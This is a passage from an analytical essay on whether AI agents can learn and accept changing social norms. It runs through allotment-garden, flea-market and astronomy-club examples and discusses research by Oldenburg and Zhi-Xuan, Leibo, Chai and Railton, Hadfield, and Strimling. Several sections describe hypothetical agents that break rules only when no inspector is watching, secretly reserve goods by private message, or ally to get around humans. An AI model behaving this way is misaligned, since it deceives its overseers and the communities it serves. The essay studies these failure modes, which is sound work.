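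Developers can reduce the ambiguity by varying the rule in training, though how well this works depends on the training objective. Suppose one of the 1,000 episodes has a limit of 60 litres and an inspector. The fixed-list agent now earns 899.1, only 0.9 less than before, so training for the highest average reward might not correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative based on regret, the gap between the best reward available in a situation and the reward the agent gets. Training that minimises the largest expected regret would concentrate on that one episode. The paper proves that this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation in its formal setting, whereas approximately maximising expected reward does not. In simulated grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

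Training that minimises regret helps with the fixed-list agent but not with the approval-seeking one. On an uninspected day, the standard-following agent earns 0.9 when it could have earned 1, so it has a regret of 0.1, while the approval-seeking agent has none. If undetected breaches earn more reward, training that minimises regret will favour them.

Even a slight concern with approval for its own sake could cause trouble. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that treats a means as an end, even slightly, can become severely misaligned in certain environments. In these environments, the agent can rarely reach the most rewarding states, but it can often be in states that yield little reward themselves and matter because of what they lead to. In a shared garden, the harvest is a rare, rewarding state, and good standing with the other members might be a common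 state that helps lead to it. An agent that also valued good standing as an end might spend every day tidying the paths where people could see it, and neglect to water the beans.

### An objective that refers to the standard

One reply to the sceptic is that designers could give the agent the objective of following the association's standard, whatever it is, and leave it uncertain about what the standard requires. The agent would then have a reason to look for evidence and, if it can use language, to ask.

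Suppose the agent puts the probability that the limit has fallen to 60 litres at 0.25. Taking 100 litres instead of 60 is worth an extra 0.1 to it, and it counts a breach as a loss of 0.3. If it takes 100 litres, its expected gain is

0.1 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.025.

If it asks a member first, at a cost of 0.02 in time and bother, it can take 100 litres when the old limit still applies and 60 when it doesn't. Its expected gain is then

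0.75 × 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.055,

so it asks. A fixed-list agent would see no point in asking, since nothing it could hear would change the rule on its list.

This reply shows that a fixed objective can require conduct that changes with the group, which the sceptic denied. But it doesn't show how to train an agent to have that objective, and the developers could not tell from the standard-following agent's score of 900 that they had succeeded.

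"The association's standard" is also open to interpretation. Imagine that the notice on the tank sets a limit of 60 litres, most members take 80, and nobody objects until someone takes 90. Three agents could all aim to follow the standard, but one might take it to be the official rule, another the usual practice, and the third the point at which people complain. They would behave identically in any training garden where the notice, the practice and the complaints agreed. An agent could also take only 60 litres from the tank and fill the rest of its cans from a neighbour's rain barrel. This would comply with the notice, which doesn't mention barrels, but the members would be furious.

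### Inferring the rule from conduct and sanctions

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) build simulated agents that infer norms by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. Each agent assumes that the others follow a common set of norms while pursuing their own interests, so if someone passes up an obvious benefit, a norm may explain why. Drawing on research on joint intentionality, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this assumption shared normativity. It lets an agent pool evidence from everyone it observes without working out what each individual believes about the norms.

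Let N be a candidate set of norms and a the actions an agent has just seen others take. The agent updates its beliefs by

P_new(N) = P(a | N) × P_old(N) / P(a).

The term P(a | N) is the probability that the others would act this way if N were in force. The agent estimates it by working out how good each action would be for someone who complied with N and treating better actions as exponentially more likely. Considering every combination of norms would take too long, so the agent updates its belief in each possible norm separately.

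In the garden, suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that the limit is now 60 litres. Members would stop at 60 or less on 90 per cent of days under the new limit, and on 30 per cent under the old one. After seeing one member stop there, the agent revises the probability to

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25.

Three more such observations raise the probability of the new limit to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.9. A sanction can be more informative. Suppose the agent takes 90 litres and a neighbour objects. If the probability of an objection is 0.9 under the new limit and 0.05 under the old one, that single objection would raise the initial 0.1 to about 0.67.

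Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their method in a simulated world where agents gather apples, keep a river clean and respect one another's territory. A newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms, out of 68 it considered possible. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits from rewards and sanctions alone need millions. It often wrongly inferred that farmers had no duty to pay the cleaner in apples, because they had to chase the cleaner to pay, which made the duty hard to fulfil.

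The newcomer also inferred norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were real. Some of the false ones overlapped with real ones, such as a duty to clean the river at a slightly different level of dirt. Others came from accidental patterns in behaviour. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, nobody moved about while it was very dirty, and some agents concluded that moving then was forbidden. Similarly, a garden agent could conclude that members must not water on Tuesdays if it had happened to rain every Tuesday.

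Language models also have trouble separating norms from habits. Wynn and colleagues placed a newcomer among agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol in every message. When the established agents also had irrelevant habits, newcomers copied them along with the rule, even when the experimenters penalised unnecessary copying.

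Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 50 arbitrary norms in simulated places such as cafés and post offices. A newcomer had 200 steps to work out a hidden norm from what other agents did and from a red cross that marked anyone who broke it. It then had to complete tasks in new situations without breaking the norm. The best model did so in 55.3 per cent of test episodes. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from watching others comply or get sanctioned. Further training did little to improve this.

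The results show that language models can infer norms, but still unreliably. They don't show how models would handle the change in June, because each norm in NormGym stays fixed throughout an episode. Every breach also draws an immediate public sanction, so the benchmark can't distinguish an agent that follows the norm from one that is only trying to avoid sanctions.

Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice a change quickly either. If long experience has left the garden agent with a probability of one in a million that the limit is 60 litres, it needs 13 observations like those above before it considers the new limit more likely than not. The update that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use contains no term for a norm's changing. One could add a step in which, before each observation, the agent allows a 1 per cent chance that the limit has switched from one value to the other:

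P_before(60) = 0.99 × P_old(60) + 0.01 × P_old(100).

Four observations are then enough, but an agent that allows for change too readily will mistake the behaviour of a few thrifty neighbours for a new rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews other ways to identify norms, including techniques that let agents adjust gradually as norms shift, without starting from scratch.

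When an agent learns by inference, it can also be unclear whose standard it is learning. In another of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, three learners started without shared norms and converged on some by watching one another and tentatively complying. Many of these norms served no purpose. If all thirty gardeners handed their watering to agents of this kind, the agents might settle on a 40-litre limit because each took the others' caution as evidence of a rule. They would be tracking a regularity in their own behaviour, and the gardeners might never have wanted such a limit.

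Perfect inference would still leave the agent's motive open. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents maximise an ordinary reward R minus the expected cost of breaking norms. For a single norm, this is

R − P(norm) × C × v,

where C is how much the agent minds breaking the norm, and v is 1 if it breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. The garden agent used the same formula when it counted a breach as a loss of 0.3. An approval-seeking agent could learn the new limit just as fast and have a C of zero, so that only the threat of detection restrained it.

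In the simulation, the designers set C high. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan reason that learning motivation matters less for machines because we can often design them to want to comply. That is true of an agent whose objective a programmer writes out as a formula, but the sceptic questions whether training produces such a motive in an agent built on a language model. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method answers the objection that an agent cannot find out about a changed standard, but it assumes, without showing, that training can make the agent care about it.

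### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without manipulating her or harming others. Developers usually aim instead to satisfy the preferences of a user, or the combined preferences of many people, but preferences change and depend partly on other people's values and norms.

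The gardeners' preferences and their standard differ in this way. If the developers ask the members how much water they would like for their own plots, most may answer 150 litres a day. Thirty plots would then need 4,500 litres a day, but the tank refills by only 2,000. If the developers instead ask how much a member may take, the answer is 60 litres. An agent that satisfied its owner's preference would therefore take too much.

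Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that training on human feedback already aims at standards, although it is usually described as learning preferences. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves. In one of their examples, most users say they would like a model that can write copyrighted stories, but they may not think a model should do so. On this view, preferences are evidence from which a model can learn a standard.

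Roles also help when rules change, because a role can require an agent to follow whatever rule is current. The requirement that a member's agent keep to the association's current limit may hold for decades, even if the limit changes every summer. Developers could train an agent on many associations with different limits and reward it for meeting this shared requirement. An agent that followed a fixed list of rules would then fail in training rather than later, when the limit next changed, although an approval-seeking agent could still pass.

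The proposal is also contractualist, meaning that it bases the standards on agreement among the people they affect. These people need to agree only on a limited set of constraints for each kind of system, not on how to rank every possible outcome. Where there is no agreement, developers could use norms that these people would accept if they negotiated.

The standard people would agree on can differ from the one they have now. Suppose the association's founders may take 90 litres and its newer members only 30, and everyone enforces this. An agent that tracks this standard takes 30 litres for a new member, while one aligned with a fair agreement might take 60, or at least object to the rule. Developers can therefore use contractualism to decide which standards an agent should follow, but detecting the standards a group already has is a different problem.

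Both problems require a group that holds the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude by warning that "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them". The allotment holders form such a group, since they know one another and share a tank. The users of a general-purpose assistant may live in a hundred countries and never deal with one another. If the developers write a standard for all of them, an agent might follow it faithfully without tracking any standard the users hold as a "we".

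### Learning that continues in deployment

The sceptic assumes that the signals stop when training ends. Developers could instead keep training the agent while it works. If they trained it for another 1,000 days under the 60-litre limit, with the same pattern of inspections, the fixed-list agent would earn

980 × 0 + 20 × 1 = 20,

while the standard-following and approval-seeking agents would again earn 900 and 902. Continued training would quickly expose the fixed list, but it would still reward approval-seeking.

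It could even damage a good objective. Suppose the inspectors get bored and miss 500 of the next 1,000 days. The approval-seeking agent then earns

500 × 0.9 + 500 × 1 = 950,

against 900 for the standard-following agent. An agent that had followed the standard would now be under much stronger pressure to learn that breaches pay when nobody checks. The members may hold one another to the limit as firmly as before. All that has changed is how well they enforce it against the agent, and its training can't tell the difference.

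An agent can also learn in deployment without changing its objective, by updating its beliefs about what the standard requires. The Bayesian agent does this, and an agent built on a language model can do something similar when it reads a new notice or records a neighbour's complaint. Someone who takes part in an association for years usually keeps up with its rules, and her attitude to them may slowly change too. Developers have reason to let an AI agent's beliefs change more freely than its objective. This protects the agent from lapses in inspection, but it also preserves any mistake in the original objective.

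### Tracking the standard without accepting it

Together, the replies describe an agent that could track the limit. Its objective would refer to the association's standard, and it would keep inferring that standard from conduct and complaints after training. The sceptic's argument doesn't show that such an agent is impossible. Developers can't confirm from an agent's score that it is of this kind, but they can look for evidence against this by changing the rule where the agent believes nobody is watching.

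Suppose the agent passes by taking 60 litres in June, whether or not it is watched, and adjusting again when the rains return in September. It may still not accept the rule. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formula, v records only the agent's own breaches. If a neighbour takes 150 litres, the agent's reward stays the same, so the agent has no reason to object unless the neighbour's excess affects the agent's own water supply.

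Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan mention that designers could add a norm requiring agents to punish violators. The garden agent would then protest when its neighbour took too much, because staying silent would also be a breach that carried a penalty. Like the spy's scolding over the empty firewood shelf, that protest would not prove that the agent accepted the rule.

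## Accounts of norm-following that do not need shared intentionality

The garden agent that protests because it would lose something by staying silent does not protest as part of a "we". On Tomasello's account, it therefore lacks what makes a norm binding. Other researchers explain norm-following without shared intentionality, and if one of them is right, the lack of a "we" may not matter.

Suppose the traders at a weekly flea market may not sell or reserve anything before a bell rings at eight. Marta has just taken a stall there, and an AI agent answers buyers' messages for the stall next to hers. At half past seven, a dealer offers each of them 200 euros for a lamp. They might wait for the bell because that is what traders like them do, because they would both be worse off in a market where nobody waited, or because they have worked out what gets punished there.

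### Completing a pattern

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, argue that people and language models both act by completing patterns. In their theory, a person in effect asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", predicts the answer and acts on it, rather than starting with a set of desires and calculating how to satisfy them.

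Her observation o ("A dealer offers 200 euros for the lamp at half past seven") enters a global workspace, a temporary store for whatever she currently has in mind. Her mind then adds a series of short texts, z₁, z₂ and so on. Some of these come from a network p, which works like a language model and completes a prompt:

zₖ ~ p( · | φₖ(o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁)).

Here φₖ turns the contents of the workspace into a prompt, and ~ means that the network draws zₖ from the probabilities it assigns to possible completions. Marta gets other texts from her memory by looking up whatever best matches the situation. The last completion is her action, and the whole episode then goes into her memory.

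If Marta remembers that traders here wait for the bell, the network will probably have her ask the dealer to come back at eight. Without that memory, she probably sells him the lamp. She doesn't need to remember everything she knows, because the network's weights already contain much of it. In one of the paper's examples, a hungry woman who sees an apple and a plate needs no memory telling her that plates are inedible.

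Leibo and colleagues use the term "decision logic" for a series of questions that leads to an action. Marta might ask what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does here. Or she might list her options, predict their consequences, and choose the option with the highest expected value. In their view, she learned both procedures from her culture.

### Precedents and sanctions

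Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. One could test for this by editing Marta's memory so that she remembers a fraction f of the traders who waited as having sold early instead. If waiting is a convention for her, the probability that she sells early rises with f, perhaps from 0.1 when f is 0 to 0.9 when f is 1. If she was waiting only because the lamp was still in the van, the edit would not change that probability.

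In this theory, a sanction conveys approval or disapproval and changes which action is more likely. Suppose Marta has a 0.7 probability of selling early. She overhears one trader say of another, "He sold before the bell again, it's shabby," and the probability falls to 0.2, although nobody has punished her. The sanction is information that influences everyone who hears of it, whereas many economic models treat a sanction as a loss to the offender.

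Leibo and colleagues define behaviour as normative when it is encouraged by a conventional pattern of sanctioning that holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers. A family's way of celebrating birthdays is too narrow to count. The definition explains why norms can be arbitrary, since precedent would have supported a different rule, such as a bell at seven, just as well. It also explains why one trader can't easily change the rule, because her behaviour adds little to the precedents that everyone else remembers. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a minority's convention spread to the whole group once the minority exceeded about 25 per cent of the group.

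However, the formal condition for a sanction is too broad, because it covers any information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more probable. If a neighbour tells Marta that lamps fetch more after eight, she also becomes less likely to sell early, but he has only given her a tip. If traders passed on this tip by convention, the condition would make waiting a norm, even though a trader who ignored it would only be foolish. Requiring a sanction to convey disapproval would exclude such cases, but the account would then need to explain how disapproving of an action differs from advising against it, which its probabilities don't capture.

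### Implicit norms and rationality

People can state explicit norms, such as the rule about the bell. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to a customer, guide behaviour although nobody can put them precisely into words. Leibo and colleagues place explicit norms in memory, where they affect behaviour only when someone recalls them, and implicit norms in the network's weights. Repetition can make an explicit norm implicit. In her first month Marta has to remember the rule about the bell, but after a year she waits without thinking about it.

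This account is an alternative to theories that divide the mind into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. A quick judgement is a short completion, while deliberation is a long chain of completions that a second task can interrupt. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, in which people under mental load kept their moral judgements but no longer showed signs of rationalising them. The result fits both this account and the two-system view.

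When the two kinds of norm conflict, the authors expect the implicit one to win, because it changes through repetition rather than argument. They compare this to the finding that changing a model's weights controls its behaviour more reliably than putting an instruction in the prompt. This is a problem for an agent that must keep up with a changing standard. If training has made waiting until eight automatic, a notice that moves the bell to nine may influence the agent less than the old habit does.

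Their most radical claim is that rationality is itself a norm, which varies between cultures. Economists learn to compare expected values, and journals reject papers that violate the axioms. A manager who makes a decision without a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. Other communities accept different justifications. Expert bow makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, were unaware of some of the trade-offs in bow design and often explained their choices by saying "it is the Hadza way". Yet they get most of their meat with these bows.

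The example shows that people can be highly effective without calculating the consequences of each choice, but not that effectiveness is a matter of convention. Whether an arrow reaches its target doesn't depend on what the elders say, and the paper accepts that feedback from the physical world can reinforce some standards of reasoning. A chimpanzee that strips a twig to fit a termite hole also chooses a suitable means, though no community demands a justification from it. The claim is therefore much more convincing about explicit procedures and accepted justifications than about instrumental rationality in general.

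Leibo and colleagues also argue that their theory is simpler than rational-choice theory, which assumes both that people maximise something and that the researcher can specify what it is. Their theory uses one mechanism, pattern completion, but the network that does the completing has absorbed a whole culture, so much of the complexity lies in its training. With suitable memories, almost any action could be a likely completion, which makes the theory hard to refute.

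### Appropriate output and acceptance

A pattern-completing trader could show all the outward behaviour involved in Hart's internal point of view. She could wait for the bell, scold others who don't, and apologise if she forgot. The theory can even distinguish the spy in the mountain valley from the local woman. He remembers that he is there under a false name, so on the night he flees, the question of what a person like him does has a different answer.

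This account has more trouble with the idea that a criticism is justified. A prisoner at roll call can ask what a prisoner in his position does, and line up with the others. He can answer that question correctly without thinking that the guards are entitled to his obedience. The same question can therefore lead to the same conduct in someone who accepts a norm and someone who only knows what is expected of him.

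Dissent raises a similar problem. Suppose the other traders regularly jeer at a stallholder's accent, and Marta tells them to stop. Leibo and colleagues' theory may explain why she speaks up, because people belong to several communities and may draw on an identity from elsewhere. But Marta means that the traders shouldn't jeer, not that people like her dislike it. The theory turns the question of whether she is right into one about which standards of justification some community enforces. It is compatible with people accepting norms, and it explains appropriate conduct well, but it doesn't explain what accepting a norm adds to that conduct.

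The theory also begins with adults who already know their culture. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that they have less to say about how culture began or how individuals acquire it. For example, someone must have been the first to wait for the bell, without a precedent to follow. This gap matters less for a language model, because it enters an existing society and has learned from that society's texts. Leibo and colleagues note that a model trained only on material from 1950 would have very different common sense about gender and authority. However, developers also train current models by reward, and a model that has learned to seek approval may act differently from a person in its role.

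### Mutual advantage

Chai and Railton argue that AI agents have a reason to follow norms that doesn't depend on habit or upbringing, even though these agents lack the pro-social dispositions that evolution gave humans. In their view, an agent with goals needs freedom, security and resources to pursue them, so it has an interest in limits on coercion, deception and domination, as humans do. They take this from social contract theory, which holds that nearly everyone can live better under mutual restraint than without it.

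They apply the argument to a superintelligence that dominates others, distorts the information they receive and monopolises resources. Such a system would obstruct the goals of other AI agents as well as those of humans, so those agents would have reason to help prevent it, even though people often picture this as a conflict between AI and humanity.

Chai and Railton don't think AI agents need moral emotions to follow norms. Companies have no unified mind, yet they can follow or violate norms, and the law can fine them or break them up. The comparison supports the claim that we can regulate AI agents through incentives. It gives less support to the idea that they would regulate themselves, because a company acts through people who can refuse to violate a norm, and an AI agent does not. For example, an accountant may refuse to falsify the books even if the fraud would pay.

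The market shows what kind of rationality the argument requires. Suppose Marta and the agent next door each earn 100 euros a day if both respect the bell, and 40 if neither does, because buyers lose patience. A trader who breaks the rule alone earns 140 that day, after which the other stops waiting too. Let d be the chance, after each market day, that the two will trade side by side again. Keeping the rule is at least as good as breaking it if

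100 / (1 − d) ≥ 140 + 40d / (1 − d),

which is true when d is at least 0.4. An agent that waits for this reason is only instrumentally rational. It has an interest in the rule's existence, but on the last day of the market it would sell the lamp at half past seven.

The same interest could still give a trader reason to become someone who keeps the rule even on the last day, since others would rather deal with such a person. Marta might adopt the market's standards to gain the others' trust and later come to think that early sellers deserve a scolding. Hart allows that people can accept a rule out of long-term interest. Mutual advantage can thus be a reason to acquire normative rationality, though it isn't the same thing. An AI agent's developers would have to bring about this change, and its partners would need some way to distinguish it from an agent that only seeks approval.

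Chai and Railton also report research on fifteen small-scale societies, where people were willing to pay to enforce their ideas of fairness and none of the societies fitted the economists' model of self-interest. This suggests humans follow norms for reasons beyond mutual advantage. AI agents might share one of our reasons for wanting norms but lack the motive that makes people enforce them even when doing so leaves them worse off.

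### When one side is much stronger

Mutual restraint depends on both sides having something to lose. Suppose the AI agent works for a wholesaler who would still earn 90 euros on a day when nobody respected the bell, because he has customers elsewhere. The agent then gains from keeping the rule only if d is at least 0.8. If the wholesaler would earn 110 euros on such a day, the agent should break the rule no matter how often the two stalls expect to meet.

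The weaker traders could unite and refuse to deal with the wholesaler. Chai and Railton expect humans and AI agents to respond to a would-be dominant system in the same way. The strategy can work as long as no single agent is stronger than all the others together, so the alliance has to form before any agent becomes that strong. But AI agents might also ally with each other and leave humans out, if humans had too little to offer or to threaten them with.

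Chai and Railton ask whether highly capable agents might come to regard human practices as obstacles and "work their way around us". They suggest giving AI agents more of a say in decisions that affect them, and doubt that such agents will treat us better than we treat them. This appeal to reciprocity needs more than mutual advantage, because an agent that is only instrumentally rational has no reason to repay past fairness once it no longer needs the people who were fair to it. An agent that still felt bound to repay them would have a motive that mutual advantage alone can't supply.

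The argument also assumes that AI agents have lasting goals. An agent that runs for one morning to sell one lamp has little interest in the market's future. Chai and Railton accept that a full answer depends on each agent's reward function.

### Reading a group's institutions

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, observes in *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, that a newcomer to a community can work out what it allows. She thinks AI agents need this ability more than they need a list of values. Norms change with people's behaviour and with the institutions that settle disputes, so an agent has to keep observing them even after it has learned them.

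She illustrates this with a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its training included no vases. A human worker paid on the same terms walks around the vase, because he imagines that if he broke it, his employer might dock his wages and other people would think him an idiot.

Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell develop the idea in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a research agenda that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in March 2026. They start from a model of self-interested agents with no innate concern for others. A "classification institution" labels some actions as punishable, and group members coordinate on punishing those actions by criticising, mocking or refusing to deal with offenders. If the punishment is predictable, members avoid the actions.

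The model therefore needs an explanation of why people bother to punish. Humans may have an innate taste for punishing. Members might also punish because others would penalise them if they didn't, or to signal that they still support the order. The last two motives are not specific to humans, so AI agents could in principle have them.

A classification institution may be no more than gossip and habit, or it may be a court or a council of elders. In the market, a traders' committee could decide whether promising a lamp by text message counts as selling it. The committee has authority because everyone expects everyone else to follow its decisions when choosing whom to punish. Such institutions can have limited powers. Among the Turkana, herders in Kenya, elders can classify new situations but have little or no ability to change long-standing norms.

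### Competence and compliance

Hadfield defines normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to particular actions and adjust. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper formalizes this with a function C, which labels each action in each situation as permissible or not, and σ, which describes how community members respond to violations. A newcomer knows neither, so it holds beliefs about both and updates them, much as the Bayesian garden agent did. Its reward consists of its material gains and the sanctions it expects. It is competent to within ε if its average result across a range of possible communities is at most ε below that of an agent that knew each community's norms from the start. If a newcomer can discover a rule only by breaking it, ε cannot be zero.

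Hadfield and her co-authors distinguish competence from normative compliance, which means following the community's classifications even when a violation would probably go unpunished. They measure it by "sanction regret", which is how many more punishable actions an agent takes than it would if it followed the group's established policy, with later actions weighted less.

Among human traders in a settled market, competence and compliance largely coincide, because nobody gains by deviating alone from the equilibrium the model describes, and neighbours would notice an early sale. But the AI agent could reserve fifty lamps by private message at seven in the morning. If this earned an extra 500 euros over a season and nobody found out, a perfectly competent agent would do it, because the fully informed agent that sets the standard of competence would. A compliant agent would give up the 500 euros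 and so count as less competent. The paper acknowledges that competence is not enough: "A competent agent is effective, while a compliant agent is trustworthy."

Compliance is also the weakest part of the proposal. The agenda describes the skills that competence requires and the institutions that would support it, but for compliance it offers mainly a measure, sanction regret. Developers would still need a way to train compliance, and the allotment example showed that rewards can favour an agent that behaves well only when watched. Sanction regret counts actions, so an agent could also keep it low out of habit or fear of a hidden inspector.

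Hadfield and her co-authors compare a compliant agent to someone guided by Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who judges whether conduct deserves blame, even if nobody would blame it. They acknowledge that sanction regret captures this only loosely. If the market classified jeering at foreigners as acceptable, an agent that jeered would have no sanction regret, but a fair-minded spectator might still condemn it.

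### Institutions for AI agents

Even a competent and compliant agent would often be unsure what its community expects. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local politician urges it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. To help with such cases, the paper proposes "Model Specification Institutions", such as citizen assemblies and juries. These would write standards, produce examples for training and answer questions that agents raise while working. Democratic procedures, rather than AI developers, would determine who sits on them.

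They also want agents to help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that ignore court orders. If AI agents replaced human trading partners and never objected to anything, people would have less reason to comply.

One difficulty is that the ability to predict punishment can serve any stable order. The paper argues that democracy depends on ordinary people refusing to go along when officials exceed their powers. Suppose a government unlawfully tells companies to dismiss its critics. An agent that only wanted to avoid punishment would obey if it expected the government to punish refusal. A compliant agent would do better only if it knew whether the government's decree or the law counted as the community's classification, which is what is in dispute.

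A questioner at Hadfield's talk worried that institutions could drift away from human interests once they no longer depended on humans to run them. Hadfield replied that aligning agents with institutions doesn't require letting the agents be voters, jurors or judges. Humans would then still decide what the norms are. This reply doesn't fully answer the worry, because the later agenda gives AI agents a share in enforcement, and people's refusal to enforce bad rules is part of what keeps institutions in check.

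### Where the accounts conflict with Tomasello

Leibo and colleagues contradict Tomasello about what following a norm involves. Tomasello thinks that people who are bound by a norm see it as belonging to a "we". Leibo and colleagues think that a conventional pattern of sanctioning is enough, and that a person can follow it without forming a "we" with those who sanction him, as the example of the prisoner at roll call shows. They also treat rational choice as something people learn through norms, whereas Tomasello finds instrumental rationality in animals that have no norms. This conflict largely disappears if they mean only the explicit procedure that economists teach. They don't conflict with Tomasello on the origins of norms, because they take society as given. They also set aside norms between familiar partners, which is where Tomasello's account begins.

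Chai and Railton mostly answer a different question, which is why agents with goals would benefit from norms. Tomasello gives a similar answer in his account of early humans who needed partners to get food. But he also distinguishes the sense of obligation from strategic concern for one's own interests. Chai and Railton would disagree with him only if they claimed that mutual advantage by itself makes an agent accept a norm. Their comparison with companies supports the weaker claim that incentives are enough to regulate an agent from outside.

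Hadfield recommends Tomasello's *The Evolution of Agency* in her talk and takes it to support her view of humans as socially normative agents. Yet the model behind her agenda derives the enforcement of norms from self-interest, without joint goals or commitments. If such an order is possible, a passer-by who rebukes a stranger isn't necessarily speaking for a "we". She and her co-authors assume self-interest for methodological reasons and don't claim that it accurately describes how people decide. To contradict Tomasello about normative rationality itself, they would have to show that someone who sees only a pattern of likely punishments in her group can still think a rebuke is deserved. Their appeal to Smith suggests that they don't believe this is possible.

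## What experiments show about AI agents and norms

An agent can predict what its group will punish without thinking that the punishment is deserved, so experiments on AI agents and norms differ in what they can show. Suppose the members of an astronomy club share a telescope, with a limit of three hours each per week, and their AI agents make the bookings. An agent might predict that the members would resent a six-hour booking, conform to the limit by booking three hours, or enforce it by objecting when another agent books six. If it accepted the limit, it would also regard its own six-hour booking as a wrong that it ought to put right. Researchers have good evidence that AI systems can predict norms, some evidence that they conform to and enforce them, and very little on whether they accept them.

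### Predicting what people find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview and a church service, to make 555 scenarios. Each of 555 participants in the United States rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating Americans would give each scenario.

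The model's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the average ratings. They differed from those ratings by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, the model was still more accurate than 553 of the participants. With the same rounding, three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more accurate than between 96 and 99 per cent of the participants.

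However, the participants gave their own ratings, while the models predicted an average. A woman who rates singing in the park at 8, but correctly believes that the average is 6, gets an error of 2 even though she knows the norm. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared standard is. This is probably true of many ratings, but the comparison would be fairer if people predicted the average too, as the researchers suggest for future work.

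The models also tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, whereas people rated it 6.43, probably because people thought of hymn books and scripture. It rated mumbling at the cinema 1.27, whereas people gave it an average of 4.00. Mumbling is rude in many places, but it is more considerate than talking normally during a film. Such errors hardly affect an average over 555 scenarios, but an agent has to act in particular ones. If agents built on different models share a mistake, they are less likely to correct one another.

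The results count against the view that a system must grow up in a community to know its everyday norms, since these models learned them largely from text. But they don't show whether the models would follow those norms, just as the anthropologist's ability to predict every scolding over firewood doesn't show whether she would chop any herself.

### Whose norms the models know

An agent that follows a collective standard also has to know which group's standard it is. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario.

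A model can misjudge how much societies differ or which societies rate a behavior higher. Suppose three societies rate eating on a bus at 0, 1 and 2. A model that answers 0.5, 1 and 1.5 gets the order right but halves the differences, while one that answers 2, 1 and 0 gets the size of the differences right but reverses the order.

All four models did badly in both respects. To compare the size of the differences, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages. A model that got the size right would have a ratio of 1, but the models' ratios averaged between 0.43 and 0.49 over the scenarios. The average correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33, and even 0.33 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variance. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking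 or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

Asking the questions in local languages helped only modestly. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the difference between their ratings, whether asked in English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's US estimates were the second closest. These answers were not unusually close to what Americans had said. An agent told only to be polite might therefore apply its own imperfect estimate of American manners.

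Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack knowledge of other societies or just fail to express it when asked in this way. Within a single society, the models' ratings were more spread out than people's, so the models don't understate every difference.

The rules of smaller groups are harder for a model to know, because nobody may have written about them. A model can't deduce from its knowledge of human culture that this astronomy club allows three hours. Wynn and colleagues point out that a group can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule by enforcing it. Tests with invented rules are therefore useful for separating learning a norm from remembering one. Language models did much worse on NormGym and other tests of this kind.

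Some researchers test agents' behavior as well as models' answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes CASA, a benchmark that assesses whether agents are sensitive to cultural and social norms while they shop online or take part in discussion forums. This comes closer to measuring whether agents conform to norms, because an agent may answer a question about manners correctly and then overlook them when it has a purchase to complete.

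### Agents that learn from punishment

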